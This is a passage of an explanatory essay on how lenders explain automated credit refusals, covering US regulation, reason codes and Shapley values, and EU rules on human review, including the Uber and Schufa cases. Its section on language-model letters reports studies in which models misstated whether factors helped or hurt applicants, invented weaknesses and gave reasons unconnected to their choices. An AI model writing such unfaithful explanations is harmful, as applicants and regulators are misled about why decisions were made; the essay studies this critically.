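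Other laws fill part of the gap. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows claims based on disparate impact, which helps applicants for mortgages but not applicants for car loans. Some states have their own rules.

### State enforcement and the Earnest settlement

In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew the circulars, Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used AI models in deciding applications. She alleged that Earnest's notices had failed to give refused applicants accurate reasons. She also alleged that Earnest had not properly tested its models for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, and had trained them on discretionary decisions by its staff.

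Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on whether its notices were unlawful. The case shows that a state could pursue inaccurate notices without the CFPB's guidance to rely on. Earnest agreed to adopt written policies for its models, test them and report regularly to the attorney general. Those steps may well make later notices more accurate, but a compliance team can carry them out without reopening any individual refusal.

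If the attorney general's allegation about the training data was right, some of the problems in Earnest's models began with people who had reviewed the files and used their discretion badly. Adding human review would not necessarily fix such problems.

States can also inspect lenders before anyone complains. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that an umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. An examiner with access to a bank's systems can compare a sample of refusal letters with the scores behind them, which an applicant cannot do.

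### What federal bank regulators said in November 2026

Federal bank regulators also enforce the notice rules, and for banks with assets of $10 billion or less they do so instead of the CFPB. In April 2026 three of them rewrote their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of models. At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring (OCC, *Bulletin 2026-13*, 2026). According to Better Markets, the new guidance expressly excludes generative AI, the kind that could draft a refusal letter. Still, by June the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks hard questions about AI, according to a Reuters report cited by Sexton (2026) in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*.

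On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The OCC took the term from a recent executive order, so the framework covers ordinary AI systems, including those that decide on credit. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, and Newsroom America reported that it contains no enforceable standards (*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026).

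The OCC addresses human review. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a "human-in-the-loop" reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. A "human-on-the-loop" actively monitors the system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". Oddly, the OCC specifies authority and practical ability only for the person who monitors. An officer who has twenty seconds per file could count as a human in the loop unless an examiner asked what the review involved.

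Banks may also base the amount of human involvement on the stakes of a decision, how easily they can reverse it and how many decisions they make. A bank that handles thousands of small loans could cite that volume as a reason for involving people less.

Morrison Foerster reports the OCC's view that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, although its opacity may make outcomes harder to explain. The CFPB addressed the same difficulty in 2022 and concluded that a lender unable to explain a refusal was breaking the law. The OCC treats this difficulty as something for a bank to consider when it designs and monitors a system. The legal result should be the same, since the duty to give accurate reasons still applies, but the OCC's framework would give examiners less encouragement to check whether a bank's reasons are true.

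Better Markets criticised the framework on 23 November for ignoring the risk that models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, its director of AI, innovation and economic opportunity, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal could call its processes credible, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Consumers refused credit already have a right to reasons, so the audits would add more than the guarantee. An auditor could check whether the reasons in a bank's letters match its model, but an audit still would not require an officer to open the applicant's file.

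That month, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that the rent and employment records lenders use in their decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A proxy is a neutral-looking factor that stands in for a characteristic such as race. Without the effects test, an applicant who suspects a proxy must show that the lender used it deliberately. She may learn more about it if her rental history came in a consumer report, because the lender must then name the company that supplied the report.

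## From score to letter: how software produces the reasons

Federal law requires a lender's reasons to match the factors its model scored, but the lender decides how to turn a score into a short list of reasons. A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. To find the reasons, the software only has to subtract her points on each factor from the average for some group of applicants, then list the factors on which she falls furthest below average.

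Suppose a lender has a pass mark of 180 and an applicant scores 140. The commentary suggests comparing her either with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. The figures below are invented. Card utilisation is the share of her card limits she is using, and inquiries are credit checks by lenders she has applied to.

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
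|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 30 | 52 | **22** | 40 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 62 | **22** |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 40 | **15** | 43 | **18** |
| Income | 45 | 45 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 140 | 182 | 42 | 195 | 55 |

A two-reason letter would list utilisation and inquiries under the first comparison, but credit history and inquiries under the second. Her top reason changes even though her record and the scorecard stay the same. Both letters list factors the lender scored, and the lender can send either one without anyone opening her file.

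The difference matters to the applicant because she could pay down her cards within months, but a longer credit history takes years. The letters would also lead her to check different parts of her credit report for mistakes. Even if she acted on the first letter and raised both factors to the average of people just above the pass mark, she would have 177 points and the lender would refuse her again.

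The scorecard has only four factors, so a letter with four reasons would hide most of this disagreement. With two hundred inputs, the choice of comparison could determine which factors she hears about. Outsiders can't easily tell how lenders make that choice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan note in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that it is unclear whether firms use either of the commentary's methods.

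### From a factor to a phrase

After ranking the factors, the software looks up a reason code for each one. A reason code is a numbered standard phrase, such as "too many recent inquiries", which the software prints in the letter. Someone at the lender, or at the company that built the score, writes the table of codes before the first application arrives.

Several inputs may share one code. Inquiries in the past six months, card inquiries in the past two years and newly opened accounts might all lead to "too many recent inquiries". The phrase may also omit whether a value was too high or too low. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job and marks down those who have stayed for five or more. If such a lender gave an applicant "length of employment" as a reason, she would probably assume that she hadn't stayed long enough.

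A mistake in the table will appear in every letter that uses the faulty entry. An officer who carefully reads an applicant's payslips won't find the mistake, because it isn't in the applicant's file.

### Shapley values

On a scorecard, each factor contributes a fixed number of points regardless of the others. In most machine-learning models, the effect of one input can depend on another. High card balances might matter little for someone with a twenty-year credit history and a great deal for someone with a one-year history. The software then has no fixed number of points to subtract for high balances.

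The usual solution is to calculate Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how players who cooperate in a game should share the winnings. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea to credit refusals at the bank Wells Fargo. The method starts from a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It replaces the reference applicant's inputs one at a time with those of the refused applicant, and records how much each replacement changes the predicted risk. Since an input's effect can depend on which others have already been replaced, the method averages each input's effect over every possible order of replacement.

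For input k in a model with n inputs, the formula is:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that have already changed, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the model's score after those changes. The sum covers every set that leaves out k. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before k, and the second is the effect on the score of changing k next.

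With two inputs, the calculation fits in a few lines. Suppose a model gives these invented risk scores, where higher is worse:

| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Low card utilisation | 10 | 14 |
| High card utilisation | 20 | 40 |

The reference applicant has low utilisation and a long history, so her score is 10. The refused applicant has high utilisation and a short history, so her score is 40. The method has to divide the 30-point difference in scores between utilisation and length of history.

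- If utilisation changes first, it adds 10 (from 10 to 20), and history then adds 20 (from 20 to 40).
- If history changes first, it adds 4 (from 10 to 14), and utilisation then adds 26 (from 14 to 40).

Utilisation's Shapley value is the average of 10 and 26, which is 18. History's is the average of 20 and 4, which is 12. The two add up to 30, and the letter would list utilisation first.

The two problems raise the score by 10 and 4 points separately, and by another 16 only when they occur together. The method assigns half of those 16 points to each input. This equal split is a convention, and it can affect which reasons applicants are given. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation raise the predicted risk by 4 units together but not at all separately, while late payments add 3 units and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 units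 each to history and utilisation, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove all 4 units, more than the applicant could gain from either factor in the letter. If a credit bureau had recorded her card balance wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone isn't a reliable alternative. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a model might apply a penalty if either of two problems is present. If an applicant has both, fixing just one would change nothing, so neither would appear in her letter.

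The number of calculations also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with ten inputs requires 1,024 scores for each refusal, and one with twenty requires about a million. Nair and colleagues consider twenty inputs manageable and suggest combining related inputs in larger models. Other Shapley methods use approximations, which raises the CFPB's earlier concern about whether lenders can validate post-hoc explanations.

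### Choosing the reference applicant

Like the commentary's subtraction method, Shapley values depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Nair and colleagues describe several options and say that lenders commonly choose a reference with values at or near the best possible. In their own example, they used the 75th percentile of each input. The resulting reference applicant had a 1.6 per cent predicted chance of default, below the 25 per cent cutoff for refusal.

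Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference point much closer to the approval cutoff, because a notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving her. Comparing her with a near-perfect borrower may emphasise shortcomings that many approved applicants share.

Even among people close to the cutoff, the choice of comparison group makes a difference. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, October 2026) tests this on simulated credit records. Gradient-boosted models combine many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Sudjianto and Burakov generated five sets of 300,000 records, refused the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants and examined 400 refusals from each set. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen once at random and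 once by picking the people whose records the model's trees treated as most similar to the applicant's.

Switching from the first method to the second changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. The data were synthetic, so the true risk formula was known, and replacing the fitted model with it changed the leading reason in only 7 per cent of cases.

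In the most extreme example they found, an applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53 per cent of her card limits. When she was compared with the randomly chosen group, which had the same average utilisation but fewer late payments, late payments accounted for more than the entire gap in her score, and stronger parts of her record offset the excess. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late at some point, but their average utilisation was 27 per cent, so card debt became the leading reason in that comparison.

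The authors also analysed 9,443 real records of home-equity borrowers, in which late payments or card debt was the leading reason for 71 per cent of refusals. But they set the cutoff themselves and had no notices that a lender had sent. The 32 per cent figure therefore shows how sensitive the method can be, but lenders' actual letters may change more or less often.

They also separate the reason for a low score from the evidence that someone is risky. If everything in a file except card debt suggests a 10 per cent chance of default, and adding the card debt raises it to 20 per cent, the card debt has supplied substantial new evidence. In the simulation, however, card debt accounted for an average of 0.42 units of the gap in refused applicants' scores but added only 0.19 units of new evidence, because late payments and inquiries had already revealed much of the same financial stress. The notice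 has to explain the gap in the score, so even a perfectly accurate one wouldn't show how much new evidence each factor supplied, which an officer deciding whether to overrule the score would also want to know.

### Overlapping inputs and grouped reasons

Lenders often measure the same problem in several ways. Suppose late payments account for 20 points of an applicant's shortfall and inquiries for 15. If the model has two nearly identical measures of late payments and relies on both equally, each accounts for only 10 points, and inquiries move to the top of the list of reasons. Grouping the two measures under one reason code would put late payments back on top.

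Nair and colleagues ran into this problem with a neural network trained on simulated data about 50,000 credit card customers. For one refused applicant, who had an 86 per cent predicted chance of default, they calculated Shapley values for ten inputs and then combined the inputs into five groups. The percentages below are shares of the gap between this applicant and the reference applicant.

| Rank | Ten separate inputs | Five groups |
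|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late accounts in the past 12 months (31%) | Late payments (76%) |
| 2 | Total amount past due (29%) | Age of credit history (30%) |
| 3 | Age of credit history (27%) | No other group counted against the applicant |
| 4 | Late accounts in the past 6 months (17%) | |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because other factors counted in the applicant's favour. The grouped version is more useful because a letter with two reasons drawn from the separate inputs would describe late payments twice and leave out the age of the credit history.

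Grouping can also make a reason less precise. Sudjianto and Burakov treated card limit, balance and utilisation as one group because any two of them determine the third. Their calculation can show that card debt counted against someone, but not whether the letter should give a high balance or a low limit as the reason. The broad label "purchasing history" has the same problem on a larger scale.

The choice of model also affects how inputs rank. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared Shapley rankings across different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs kept similar ranks from model to model, but those in the middle often changed rank. The study recommends extra scrutiny before lenders use such inputs in explanations to customers. In a letter with four reasons, the third and fourth may well come from these middle-ranked inputs.

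### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show that tests of how faithful an explanation is can also conflict, so a lender may not be able to settle all this by testing several explanations and keeping the most faithful one. They built a small model with four inputs and a score of 20, then compared three explanations of that score. Each explanation gives every input a number for its importance, and a letter based on it would name the two inputs with the highest numbers.

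| Test | Names inputs 1 and 2 | Names inputs 2 and 3 | Names inputs 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the effect of changing each input alone (lower is better) | **0** | 25.5 | 28 |
| Score lost when only the named inputs remain (lower is better) | 19 | **13** | 14 |
| Score lost after removing the named inputs (higher is better) | 14 | 15 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one test, and the first and last name none of the same inputs. The example was built to produce this conflict, so it doesn't show how often real credit models behave this way. But it shows that a lender can truthfully report that its explanations passed a faithfulness test even though another respectable test would have ranked different reasons higher.

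The three tests disagree because they measure different things. The first checks whether the explanation predicts the effect of changing one input. The second checks whether the named inputs are enough to produce the score, and the third measures how much the score depends on them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test must depend on the explanation's purpose. A notice meant to help applicants find errors should direct them to entries whose correction would make a large difference. The commentary doesn't specify which test a lender should use, so an examiner must choose one before checking whether the reasons match the decision.

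### Choices that nobody makes about the applicant

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that explanations like these only appear to be automatic. When a letter names only a few of many factors, someone has to decide how to choose them. Much of that decision is a matter of judgment, even when software carries it out.

To compare income, measured in dollars, with employment, measured in years, the software needs a common scale. Based on one lender's data, an extra $5,000 of income might count as much as another year in a job, while based on a competitor's, it might take $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different reasons, and neither scale reflects how hard it would be for her to earn more or stay longer in her job.

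The lender must also decide what the letter is for. Principal reasons are the factors that counted most heavily against an applicant, while a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval. If an applicant has a serious bankruptcy and slightly high card balances, a lender giving principal reasons might cite the bankruptcy, while one giving a counterfactual explanation might cite the balances. Citing the balances gives her something to act on, but it could hide that the decision depended mainly on something she cannot change. The authors consider this especially worrying when that factor is a characteristic such as race.

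Useful advice requires further assumptions. If a letter suggests a higher income, the applicant may change jobs to get it and lose points for length of employment, a factor the letter didn't mention. A lender would need to know a lot about the applicant's life to avoid such mistakes, and collecting that information would invade her privacy. The lender could instead offer her many alternative explanations, but enough of them would reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

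These choices give lenders a new kind of power. A lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for a loan at the most profitable interest rate, and the applicant might not realise that a cheaper loan was possible. A lender could also try several explanation methods on past refusals and adopt the one that produced the fewest complaints. Every letter might still name only factors that the model had scored.

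People therefore do exercise judgment over the reasons in an automated letter, because they choose the reference group, the scale, the grouping and the wording. But they usually make those choices once for all applicants, as a compliance officer does when editing the checklist, without considering whether the lender should refuse any particular person.

### Letters that language models write

Reason codes look like standard phrases, but a language model can turn the same calculation into several paragraphs about the applicant's own circumstances. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five models on this task, using 100 unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, one on credit, one on employment and two on education. For each prediction, the models received the person's details, averages for successful applicants and the three factors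 with the largest Shapley values, and wrote an explanation of up to 250 words.

One resulting letter told a loan applicant that a 48-month repayment period was "dramatically longer than the average of around 18 months" among approved applicants. It also discussed the applicant's bank balance and said the credit history had helped. The letter is far more specific than anything on the federal checklist, but software could produce it without anyone knowing about the applicant.

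The letters were not always true. The authors checked how often each model correctly stated whether a factor had helped or hurt the person.

| Model | Loan refusals | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 81% | 90% |
| Ministral 14B | 68% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61% | 71% |

The two most expensive models did best, so a lender could avoid most of these errors by paying for a better one. In 86 per cent of the remaining errors, the model presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In the loan data, for example, having no current account counted in an applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini got such counterintuitive factors wrong every time. A lender that sent those letters would be giving applicants reasons that had not counted against them, which the commentary forbids.

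An officer who approves the drafts may not catch these mistakes. If she opens the file, she will see that the applicant really has no current account, so the explanation will seem sensible. To find the error, she would have to compare the draft with the Shapley values. An officer could check whether a letter is faithful without reviewing whether the decision was right, or vice versa.

Some models also made up reasons when they had been given none that supported the decision. In a third of the student cases, the system had assigned the student to remedial classes even though all three leading factors favoured the student. Mistral Large and Ministral sometimes presented those strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". The models completed these letters, whereas a person drafting one might, like Schauer's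 judges, have found that they could not justify the decision in writing and looked at the case again.

In the employment data, GPT-4o mini correctly described the effect of the most important factor for 70 per cent of men but only 37 per cent of women, because women more often had the amount of work experience that it got wrong. Hiding the person's sex from the model would not have solved this, since the amount of experience triggered the error.

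The study treats the Shapley values as correct and tests only whether the letters report them accurately. Even a perfect score would therefore not show whether the earlier choices about reference groups and grouping were sound. The cases also came from public datasets, some of them old, not from a lender's own system.

### True reasons that don't help

A language model may give a true reason for a denial and still give poor advice. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models for requests that fixed rules had denied, including applications for food assistance, student aid and public housing. In one case, a family had too many assets to qualify for public housing and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to disqualify them. A small open model, Gemma 4 12B, mentioned only the assets, so the family could have brought those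 below the limit, reapplied and been turned down because of the home.

Arunkumar calculated whether changing the facts in each explanation could have reversed the decision. When several rules blocked a request, the share of explanations that passed this test ranged from 23 per cent for the weakest model to 99 per cent for the strongest. The leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, all scored at least 92 per cent. Most of the weaker models did better when asked to list every rule that applied.

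Whether an explanation gave a correct reason barely helped predict whether it passed. A regulator that checked only whether each reason was true could therefore approve a letter that leads someone to fix the wrong thing, or only one of several things. The invented scorecard applicant who reached 177 points had the same problem, although she had to meet a points total rather than a set of separate rules.

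When a language model both makes the choice and explains it, there is no separate calculation to check the explanation against. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between short profiles in a question-answering task and state what a rejected option lacked. In about 32 per cent of specific complaints, the supposedly missing information was already in the profile.

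Rastogi then took cases where the information really was missing and added it. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. A second group showed no clear effect, and in some tests even the position of an irrelevant sentence mattered. The stated reasons thus seem somewhat connected to some of the choices, but not enough for an applicant to rely on them. These were small models answering factual questions, so a stronger model in a lending system may have different error rates.

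### Why personal wording no longer proves anything

Before language models, an applicant could reasonably treat a detailed, personal letter as evidence that an officer had reviewed the case. To write that an applicant's repayment period was 48 months when most successful applicants asked for 18, an officer had to find the applicant's figure in the file and know something about what successful applicants requested. Such detail took time, and an officer who had not examined the case usually used stock phrases.

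Language models have removed the extra cost of wording each letter individually. The software already has the applicant's details from calculating the score, and it can insert them into as many letters as the lender wants. If a regulator responded to vague templates by requiring individual wording, lenders would probably send better-looking letters produced by the same process. Applicants might find these letters easier to understand, but might also trust them more and be less likely to ask whether anyone had looked at their case.

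If the loan applicant had explained on her form that she was moving house, a sensible response in the letter might suggest that a person had read the form, but a language model could have written that response too. Records of which documents the officer opened, how long the officer spent on them and how often the officer reverses the software's proposal would be better evidence. An applicant who receives only the letter doesn't see those records.

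## When adding a person removes the duty to explain: Uber drivers, Schufa and the newer EU laws

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether the refusal came from a score or a loan officer. In the European Union, the strongest right to an explanation has applied only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An organisation that adds a person may therefore no longer have to explain its decisions, even if that person only clicks to approve them.

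Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. These are decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that software makes without meaningful human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

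A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person affected obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. A lender can therefore involve an officer at either of two points under Article 22. The officer can decide each case from the start, which keeps the lender outside the article. Or, if an exception applies, software can refuse applicants automatically and the officer can look only at the cases of those who ask.

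Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. Article 15 comes close, because it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), adds the argument of several scholars and the EU's data protection regulators that people can't contest a decision without knowing its grounds. In a later case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice dealt with what such an explanation must contain.

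### How a sign-off can remove the explanation

Article 15 refers to the decisions in Article 22 and grants the information "at least in those cases". On a narrow reading, the right to this information applies only when a decision is solely automated. On that reading, if the car loan applicant had applied in the EU before the newer laws took effect, her rights would have depended on what the officer did.

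| What happened to her application | Does Article 22 apply? | Can she demand an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Software refused her with no person involved | Yes | Yes |
| An officer clicked "approve" without opening the file | Yes, but the lender may deny it | Yes, if a court or regulator sees through the sign-off |
| An officer read the file and refused her | No | No |

Under the regulators' guidelines that Metikoš cites, human involvement must be more than a symbolic gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the lender describes its own process, and applicants can't tell whether their case belongs in the second row or the third. If paying someone to sign off without reviewing costs less than explaining decisions and reviewing them on request, the lender has a reason to do it, and applicants would then get less explanation and no more review.

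The third row is also open to question. An applicant whose officer read the file may still need to know how the software scored her, since the officer may have relied heavily on the score. Metikoš objects to the narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial supporting role even when a person makes the final decision.

Two Amsterdam District Court rulings from March 2021 show that drivers' right to an explanation could depend on whether a person took part in the decision. The court ordered Ola, a ride-hailing company, to explain the logic of a fully automated decision about its drivers. van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised such a right. The other case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that software detected possible fraud and that two employees then had to agree before it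 closed an account. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the case, the judge concluded from this that there had been human intervention. Uber's drivers therefore did not get an explanation.

### What Uber could show on appeal

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola. One concerned the four closed accounts. In the other two, drivers wanted information, including how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Metikoš reports that the court granted most of the requests.

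Uber again relied on its two reviewers. According to Uber's account, summarised in the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software applied dozens of rules to look for several kinds of fraud. Two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision under internal protocols that required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud. As described, this was close to meaningful human review.

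Uber had much less evidence that the team worked this way. It did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions about three of the four drivers, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team, based in Kraków, had spoken to a driver after a warning and a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. The court held that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Those three dismissals were therefore solely automated, and Uber had broken Article 22. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, notes that this overturned the lower court's finding about human review.

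Uber's own privacy notice also fitted poorly with its defence. In the notice, Uber had told users that it used automated decision-making, and gave the deactivation of users found to have committed fraud as an example.

The court, however, rejected the fourth driver's claim under Article 22 and his request for information about the automated process. Uber said that someone had interviewed him before it closed his account, and he did not dispute this. The court found that the interview made real human involvement plausible enough to defeat both.

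Uber's message to this driver had described the conduct it objected to, while its messages to the other three gave no specifics. The driver who received the more informative message also received the more personal process, but four drivers are far too few to establish a pattern, and the message was not what persuaded the court.

The court was right to look for contact with the drivers, because a conversation leaves evidence and requires the reviewer to put some kind of case to the driver. But contact is an imperfect measure of involvement, since a reviewer could study a driver's trips for an hour without phoning him, or interview him with the outcome already decided. Because the court inferred real involvement from the fact that an interview took place, a cautious company would have reason to schedule calls.

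Putting the burden of evidence on Uber mattered more. *Morgan* usually stops US courts from probing an official's thinking, but the Amsterdam court did not need to know what the reviewers thought. It asked Uber for evidence that they had done something, and a written protocol was not enough. A company that expects to be asked for such evidence has a reason to keep records of individual reviews, and it is difficult to keep accurate records unless someone carries out the reviews.

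### The narrow reading survived

The appeal court did not count a symbolic reviewer as a real one, but it still limited the right to an explanation under Article 15 to solely automated decisions, the rule that had made symbolic reviewers attractive. According to Metikoš, the court accepted that the Dutch text, read literally, could cover more decisions, but relied on the English and French versions to read it narrowly. He finds this unconvincing because "at least in those cases" can be read broadly in both those languages too. Austria's data protection authority had granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

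The drivers who won had trouble getting their explanations. Uber argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The appeal court ruled that these concerns did not justify withholding everything, since Uber could give partial information. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied in the cases of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to a news report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. Uber still maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions. The payments penalised Uber for not explaining the dismissals and did not require anyone to reconsider them.

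### The 2026 fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. According to the French regulator's summary, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" both when Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud and when it temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings.

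Uber has appealed. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that temporary suspensions were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the temporary suspensions, which the authority also considered unlawful because drivers suddenly lost their income from Uber.

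A fine of €825 million could change a company's calculations, since it would pay for about 41 million reviews at €20 each. But the authority found that nobody was involved, which is easier for a regulator to prove than that somebody was involved only in name. A company worried about a similar fine could hire people to review cases properly, or it could hire people to click through them without proper review and hope that nobody asks for the evidence that Uber lacked in 2023.

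Some automated decisions also happen too often for a person to review each one. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a 2026 collective action recorded in Rechtspraak, the claimants argue that Uber's software breaches Article 22 whenever it sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses which driver to offer it to. No reviewer could study every ride while the passenger waited. If the claimants succeed, Uber would have to find a lawful basis for automating these decisions or change how it makes them, and a nominal reviewer would be especially hard to defend.

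### Schufa and scores that settle the outcome

The Uber reviewers and the software belonged to the same company. In lending, one company often calculates the score while another decides on the loan, so each can say the other is responsible.

A lender refused a woman in Germany a loan after receiving a poor score from Schufa, the country's main credit bureau. She asked Schufa what data it held about her and how it had used them. Schufa gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the lending decisions.

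If that were the whole legal position, she might never have received an explanation. Schufa would owe none because it had made no decision. The lender might owe none either if an officer had approved the refusal, and even if it did owe one, it generally wouldn't know how Schufa had calculated the score.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice closed this gap in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also warned that a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

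The test is how much the score influences the outcome, so it doesn't require finding out how hard the officer worked. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a lender's usual cutoff and its officers refuse 990 of them. The lender appears to draw strongly on the score. Some officers may have read every file and agreed with the software, while others clicked through, but the applicant doesn't have to prove which. The test therefore handles a diligent reviewer who almost never changes anything better than the Amsterdam approach does.

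If the officers had approved 400 of the 1,000, the result would be less clear, because the Court set no percentage. The applicant would also have trouble finding out how often officers depart from a score, since lenders don't normally tell refused applicants this.

A lender can respond by giving its officers more real freedom, which would increase human review, but it could also merely describe the score as one factor among many. Even when Article 22 applies, the bureau's duties may not lead anyone to reconsider the loan. A Schufa employee could correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, but could not consider the applicant's house move and approve her car loan.

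### Consumer credit: explanation and review together

EU lawmakers took another approach in two newer laws, which don't depend on showing that nobody was meaningfully involved.

| Law | When the right arises | Explanation? | Human review of the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision | Yes | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | Yes, on request | Yes, on request |
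| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk AI system's output | Yes, on request | No |

The Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, though not mortgages, and the national rules implementing it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), an applicant can ask for human intervention whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. She can obtain a clear explanation, give her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and its decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) stresses that the explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision.

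These rights still apply when a lender adds an officer, whether the officer only clicked a button or spent an hour on the file, because the assessment still involved automated processing. The lender could avoid the duty only by giving up such processing, which few lenders are likely to do. Colorado's 2026 law also has to distinguish software that matters to a decision from software that doesn't.

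The Directive also makes the explanation part of human intervention. An officer who has to explain the assessment, listen to the applicant's reply and then review the decision has good reasons to open the file. If the applicant says she made several credit applications because she was moving house, the officer learns something the software may not have taken into account.

But this review happens only after the refusal, and only if the applicant asks. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people and 2 per cent of them request a review. At €20 per review, the lender would spend €4,000 on those 200 files, compared with €200,000 to review all 10,000 before refusing them. The other 9,800 applicants could have been refused by an employee who only clicked to accept a score.

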